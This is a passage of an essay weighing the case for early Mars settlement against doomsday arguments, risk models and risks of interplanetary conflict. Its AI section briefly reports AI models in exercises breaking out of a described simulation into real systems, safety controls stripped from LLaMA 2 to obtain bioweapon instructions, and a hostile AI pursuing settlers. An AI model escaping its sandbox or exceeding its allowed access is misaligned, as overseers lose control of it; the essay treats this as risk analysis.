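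They also supply what Häggström and Caves say is missing, a prior probability for each possible lifetime. Gott uses a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime, so a lifetime of 10 to 100 years and one of 10,000 to 100,000 years are equally likely. The chance of arriving at any particular moment in a lifetime is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T², so the chance that the future is at least k times as long as the past is 1/(1+k), as before. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proved that the 1/T prior is the only one whose predictions don't depend on the date or the unit of time.

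This persuaded at least one critic, Monton. In 2001, he and Roush had argued in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that the reasoning is self-refuting, but by 2005 he thought it was mostly right when no other information is available.

That condition rules out most of what Abney wants to do. Bostrom says that people have plenty of other information about humanity's prospects, and they also have plenty about interstellar probes. Engineers know how fast the Voyagers' power is fading, and space agencies know what they plan to launch next. Someone who wants to know whether the interstellar age will last should look at these facts first, but they are of little use for predicting extinction. The geyser story also works only if the visitor didn't come to the park to watch the first geyser start.

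Some doomsday arguments use prior information properly. The philosopher John Leslie asks how a person's place in the order of births should change the odds they give to different totals of people who will ever live. In Bostrom's example, the total is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone who gave the smaller total a 5% chance should raise it to about 98% on learning that they are roughly the 60 billionth person. One common reply is that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, which cancels the shift. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, presents a version that he says avoids this reply, while Bostrom thinks the argument ultimately fails. But even if Leslie is right, his argument only raises whatever probability one first gave the smaller total. It doesn't depend on Voyager 1, so it would not support Abney's dates.

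### From the end of the probes to the end of humanity

Abney specifies that his range is the time left to "a civilization that sends interstellar robots". A civilization could stop sending them without anyone dying. The Voyagers will stop transmitting when their plutonium power sources run down, as Centauri Dreams notes in *Holiday Reprise Voyager to a Star* (2024), and governments might decide not to replace the probes. Humanity has also continued since crewed Moon landings stopped in 1972 because the programme ended.

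Even if the range did measure the time left before extinction, it wouldn't show that settling Mars would help. A settlement can't change the odds if elapsed time alone fixes them. If it can change them, the forecast leaves out relevant information by ignoring whether people build one. In his own version of the argument, Gott puts the chance that humanity will colonize the galaxy at only about one in a billion, because a settled galaxy would contain at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far, which would make us extraordinarily early.

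Leslie avoids this problem because he lets people's choices affect the starting odds. He hopes his argument will make them more careful, and he suggests measures such as nuclear disarmament and an early-warning system for meteors. Both would protect people on Earth much sooner than a settlement could.

### How long a settlement would take

Gottlieb thinks a settlement needs about a million people to be a reliable refuge. One study puts the minimum viable population at 110, but its author admits that infertility, inbreeding or a few bad accidents could destroy such a small group. Gottlieb uses a fairly large city, with about a million people, as a rough guide to how much a settlement would have to produce to survive serious damage.

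Gottlieb cites a 2019 study by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt, which estimates that it would take at least a century just to make a million people on Mars self-sufficient in food. The settlers would eat plants, insects and meat grown from cells, and would need some 9,000 miles of underground tunnels for farming. Gottlieb expects settlement to take much longer, since the estimate leaves out the time needed to develop a ship that can carry people safely. He adds that aiming for only half a million people might not save much time, because building the first infrastructure could be the slowest part. As Chasin (2019) reports in *Space Settlements*, Elon Musk was more optimistic in 2016. He forecast a self-sustaining community of a million within 40 to 100 years, with the first people arriving in the mid-2020s, though nobody has arrived yet.

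Abney's range of 134 days to 557 years includes the century a settlement would need to feed itself, but even if work began today, there would be a seven in eight chance that the interstellar age ended first. Waiting 20 years would lower the chance of finishing in time from 12.5% to about 10.6%. If the stakes are as high as Abney thinks, a drop of about two percentage points matters a lot. But someone who believed these numbers should probably spend first on whatever could make Earth safer within the next few decades.

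The National Space Society's *Critique of A City on Mars* makes a simpler case for haste that doesn't need Gott's rule. It argues that people should push as hard as they can because nobody knows how long humanity will be able to settle space, and a self-supporting civilization there will take centuries to build. This better reflects the uncertainty. However, speed makes a difference only if the opportunity lasts long enough for a fast programme but not for a slow one.

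### Waiting, and never starting

The philosopher James Schwartz accepts a duty to settle space in principle but denies that it is urgent. Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, argues that for the foreseeable future settlements will not effectively protect humanity, and that scientific exploration should come first. He also worries that settlers and their descendants would be exploited, and he thinks settlement would be wrong if it reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Need To Ask Before Settling Space?*, call for a "humanitarian review" of settlement plans, including those meant to save humanity.

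Natural dangers give little reason to reject this advice. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb cites an estimate that humanity could expect to last another 87,000 years if natural threats were the only ones. Häggström puts the risk from asteroids at one or two in ten thousand per century, according to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016). On those figures, spending a few decades on research first would add very little risk, so the case for hurrying has to come from dangers that people create.

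Gottlieb worries that if one generation waits, later ones will too. A refuge mostly benefits people who don't exist yet and can't demand anything, so each generation has a selfish reason to leave the work to the next. He calls this buck-passing. People also tend to care less about those who will live later. In one telephone survey, respondents were willing to give up 45 lives a century from now to save one life today. Another study found ratios as high as 243 to 1, though the ratio fell to about 3 to 1 when the question was worded differently.

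Governments have the same weakness, because politicians face elections every few years. Even the Apollo programme, which lasted only about a decade, lost public support. In one 1972 survey, over 60% of Americans thought the country was spending too much on space. Gottlieb also does not expect commercial projects to lead to a refuge by themselves. A company mining helium on the Moon might need a small outpost, but it would have no reason to pay for a city.

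This is a better reason to start early than anything in the interstellar doomsday argument, since it relies on how people are known to behave. But Gottlieb also warns that, unless institutions change, large settlements may be most likely under the conditions where the danger of mass suffering is highest. Schwartz's advice also need not be buck-passing, because a generation that learned whether people can have healthy children in low gravity, and how to grow food on Mars, would be doing part of the work that any later settlement needs.

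## Would settlements make extinction less likely, even from AI?

The best reasons for settling space soon come from dangers that people create, such as AI, the main subject of Abney's 2025 talk. He thinks AI could kill everyone on purpose or by accident. One example in his slides is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine told to make paperclips that turns everything it can reach, including people, into more of them. He looks to space partly because he doubts that the usual safeguards would work against a danger this large.

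### Why testing may not be enough

Abney thinks that extensive, realistic testing in virtual environments before using an AI on real people could make many of its risks acceptable, even catastrophic ones. In practice, such tests can affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports four cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models whose instructions described a simulation without internet access broke into real systems through a misconfigured connection. Abney also suggests that governments could require audits, but admits that some companies would exploit loopholes to pass them without a meaningful review.

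People improve tests and audits by learning from the failures these miss. The first-generation problem rules out this learning for an existential risk, and it also makes such a risk hard to prove. Regulators who act only on objective evidence that a risk is unacceptable may have to wait until a first generation has suffered from it. Abney thinks a kill switch, which would let a person stop an AI when something went wrong, does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to notice the failure in time.

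This may be too bleak, since people can learn from the smaller failures of weaker systems, though those lessons may not carry over to a system that could kill everyone. A settlement is attractive because it might still work after everything else had failed. If an AI killed everyone on Earth, settlers could learn from the mistake, provided the AI did not kill them too.

### Asteroids and minefields

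Abney distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. His example is death by asteroid while living on Earth's surface. If the risk is one in 10,000 per century, it adds up to about 1% over 100 centuries. A step risk comes from making a single transition and disappears afterwards. Abney's example is crossing a minefield, where the danger is the same whether the crossing takes one minute or ten.

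He treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, as a step risk, at least if it would improve very quickly once it existed. He then asks whether people should slow or stop research on it, given that success would reduce other risks to humanity. He doesn't answer this in the slides, but the answer depends partly on how large those other risks would be while people waited. Suppose, with invented numbers, waiting a century would cut the risk of the step from 10% to 9%. Waiting would clearly be worth it if the risk from other dangers during that century were only one in 10,000, but it would do more harm than good if that risk were 5% and a successful AGI would have removed it.

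The minefield comparison leaves out what people do with the extra time. Walking slowly doesn't help by itself, but someone who uses the time to look for mines is safer. Researchers could likewise use a delay to learn how to control AGI.

A settlement can protect people from state risks for as long as it lasts, but from a step risk only if it is self-sufficient before the step. A Mars settlement would probably need at least a century just to feed itself, so it would be ready too late unless AGI were that far away, which now looks very unlikely, or governments held back research for that long. A government able to enforce such a pause would already have a more direct protection than Mars. The case for settlement is stronger if every new generation of AI brings a new danger, because AI would then be more like a state risk and even a late refuge might help.

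### Which disasters would settlers escape?

The value of a second world depends on how likely one disaster is to strike both. Suppose two settlements, or Earth and one settlement, each face a 10% risk of destruction. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the risks are fully correlated, so that whatever destroys one also destroys the other, the chance is 10%. Most cases are somewhere in between. If nine of the ten percentage points came from disasters that would destroy both, the chance of losing both would be just over 9%. Adding a hundred settlements exposed to the same disasters could not bring it below 9%.

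Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten each planet almost independently. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settlement would make humanity much safer, but he grants in *High risk, low reward* that such disasters are exceedingly unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. However, they seem to be a small part of the danger. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, the risk from natural disasters at one in 10,000 and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. On these figures, a settlement that fully protected humanity from natural disasters and climate change would remove less than 1% of the total risk. Ord thinks much of the rest comes from engineered diseases and from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's.

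Engineered diseases are harder to classify. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a disease would be unable to get it to another planet. This seems too quick, because the release might be an accident, or the attackers might care only about enemies on Earth. The journey to Mars takes months, so symptoms of a fast-acting disease would appear on the way and the settlers could refuse to let the ship land, though a slow-acting disease might still get through.

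One of the dangers in Abney's slides is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. He cites testimony to Congress in 2023 that a team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Meta's model LLaMA 2, which then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. A settlement might well survive this kind of disaster, where people use AI as a tool, but an AI that was itself trying to kill everyone would be much harder to survive.

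### Could a hostile AI reach the settlers?

Ord calls the risk from AI with the wrong goals "almost completely correlated" across planets. He says the same of vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. If he is right about AI, a settlement would be nearly useless against the danger Abney's talk was about.

Matthew Rendall disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad. A hostile AI that spread as information would need someone to receive it, and Rendall doubts that every settlement would be listening. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and would want little contact with it. Others might cut themselves off to protect humanity, either by using their own advanced AI to block communications or by giving up modern technology altogether. Rendall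 accepts that many settlements would fail to keep the danger out, but with enough of them, humanity would need only a few to succeed.

One commenter on Rendall's post objected that an AI would not need a receiver, because sending a machine to kill people is far easier than sending people to live somewhere. Rendall replied that the AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits at the edge of the solar system, and that the hermits might see the attack coming. The commenter answered that an AI that wanted all available resources would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto as an isolated island on Earth.

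The objection is stronger than Rendall allows, and Abney's own argument about alien probes supports it. He assumes that self-copying robots could travel at 1/40 of the speed of light. At that speed, a probe could cover the shortest distance between Earth and Mars in about two hours and reach the nearest star in about 170 years. If such probes are possible, a superintelligent AI could presumably build them. Abney can't easily use them to argue that the lack of any sign of aliens is worrying and then assume that an AI couldn't reach Mars.

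Giving up technology would not help the first settlers either. People on Mars would need machines to make air, so a return to Stone Age life would kill them. They would also depend on Earth for equipment in the early years, so they could not isolate themselves when the settlement was weakest. Rendall's reply gives some reason to think Ord's "almost completely" is too strong for many scattered, well-defended settlements, but Ord is probably close to right about a single town on Mars.

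### Why lasting danger lowers the stakes

Thorstad also challenges the idea that reducing existential risk must be enormously valuable. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, this comes to only 4v, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, it comes to 999v.

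Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f but leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of extinction this century falls by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and the chance of later ones. So the reduction is worth:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century (0.1v), whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A fixed percentage-point reduction is worth less when the danger is high, because people who escape one disaster will probably meet another soon afterwards. Taking 0.1 percentage points off this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is normally 0.2% per century, and 0.005v if it is normally 20%.

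This is a problem for Abney's consequentialist argument, which treats extinction as a near-infinite loss. The loss can be that large only if humanity would otherwise have had a very long future, and it probably wouldn't if the risk stayed high. The argument does somewhat better if later centuries are more valuable than this one. But even if their value grew with the square of time, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth less than five times as much as the present century.

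Thorstad thinks the best way around the problem is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4v. Settlement is one of the main reasons people give for expecting the danger to end. If it would make humanity safe for good, everything that helps people survive until then becomes much more valuable, including measures unrelated to space.

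Thorstad doubts that settlement would reduce extinction risk soon enough. People living many light years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from another star, but no one will live that far apart for many millennia. The value of a permanent reduction also depends heavily on which risks settlement removes. In Thorstad's formula, cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century of human existence and r is the risk per century. If settlement removed 90% of a 20% risk forever, it would be worth 45v. If it removed only the natural and climate risks in Ord's estimate, and the total would otherwise stay at one in six per century, it would be worth about 0.04v, or four years of human existence.

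In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage the other risks. Rendall considers this omission a major gap. Abney raises the same possibility when he says that success with AGI would decrease other risks. If they are right, humanity's long-term safety depends much more on how AGI turns out than on whether people settle Mars.

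### Would settled worlds fight?

Settlement could also create dangers. Abney's slides mention that it might extend or worsen conflicts on Earth. In an earlier chapter, "Space War and AI", in Masakowski's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2020), he considers conflicts in space inevitable and thinks people may resolve them by force if there is no established system of government, as they usually have on new frontiers. He argues that the ethics of war relies on assumptions about life on Earth, and that people will have to rethink it for a place where survival is already difficult and robots with superhuman abilities do the fighting.

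Torres goes further and argues that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Torres summarises the argument in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Natural selection would change distant populations, and their own technology would probably change them faster. They would also develop different languages, religions and political systems, until they could hardly understand one another. Without trust, each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see its weapons as a threat. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

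Governments partly solve this problem on Earth by keeping order. Torres thinks space is too big for a government to do the same. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light years away, so a call for help would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to arrive. Deterrence might fail too, because with so many civilizations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Each civilization would then have a reason to strike first.

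The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that distance would protect settlements as well as divide them. After a very long journey, an invading force would face defenders who knew the area and had all their resources nearby. It would also gain little by stealing, since the defenders could destroy whatever it wanted and billions of other stars would be undefended. He also dismisses Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 stars the size of the Sun entirely into energy.

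These are good answers to the threat of interstellar wars of conquest, but weaker ones to the security dilemma, in which a civilization attacks out of fear rather than for gain. Ćirković expects that beings who are no longer biological will have lost the aggression that evolution gave humans, but they could fear a neighbour's weapons without being aggressive by nature. He admits that conflict has other causes and says the burden is on Torres to show that they would dominate.

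Ćirković is more convincing when he separates settlement of the solar system from settlement of the galaxy. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so a government could respond to events on Mars. Nor would the people of a Mars town become an alien species any time soon. He adds that humans could become just as diverse on Earth, where they would be much closer to their enemies. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would also support suppressing diversity on Earth, which Ćirković finds repugnant. For Abney's purposes, then, Torres's argument has little bearing on the first settlements. But the great distances Ćirković relies on would not protect those settlements either.

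The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more worried about the near future. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan, 2024) reviews his book *Dark Skies* and reports that he fears that weapons in space will make nuclear war on Earth more likely, that expansion will encourage an authoritarian world state, that someone will use asteroid-deflection technology to aim an asteroid at Earth, and that a Mars colony will eventually go to war with Earth. Deudney wants humanity to put off ambitious expansion for at least several centuries.

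The worry about asteroids applies to Abney's robots as much as to his settlers, since he wants machines to deflect asteroids. Ord also thinks that research on deflection would be a bad idea, because its military and mining uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Milligan replies that the technology needed to aim an asteroid at Earth could also turn it away, so the danger might peak for a limited period and then decline. He accepts that the risks are real but doubts that anyone can predict the outcome as confidently as Deudney does, or that there is a realistic way to make governments give up their plans.

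Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival but thinks its risks could outweigh all the benefits. A colony that wanted independence might have to fight for it, and extremists might found colonies. Developing the technology to settle space could also speed up the invention of new ways to destroy humanity. Kovic therefore wants work on governing space to start now, though there has been little progress on it in recent decades.

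### What else could the money do?

Abney also doubts settlement because the money might do more good elsewhere. In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum (2016), a consequentialist, says humanity should eventually settle space on an immense scale. He calculates that a civilization using the light of a billion stars until they burned out could have about 10²³ times as much energy as is available on Earth. But nobody knows what such a civilization would cost to build, or whether it is possible. If it also cost 10²³ times as much as reducing poverty, it might not be worth the effort.

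Baum concludes that the main priority now should be to prevent disasters that could end civilization, such as nuclear war and pandemics. People can still settle space later as long as civilization survives, and waiting gives them time to work out which options are best. He would support settlement now only in exceptional circumstances.

Baum, like Bostrom, treats settlement as something to enjoy after humanity is safe, while Abney treats it as a way of becoming safe. Even on Abney's view, settlement should be compared with other forms of prevention by how much risk each removes per dollar. Settlement currently compares badly because it would come late and probably do little against the largest dangers.

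Space settlement also has cheaper alternatives on Earth. Ćirković, who strongly supports settlement, says that refuges, food stockpiles and protected stores of data and DNA could help humanity survive natural and human-made catastrophes, though he thinks some of these would work better in space. A refuge on Earth wouldn't survive everything that a Mars settlement would, but its builders could finish it much sooner, and the people inside could walk out and start farming when the danger had passed. Ćirković also asks how much humanity should spend on colonizing the Moon and Mars when it has never seriously colonized Antarctica.
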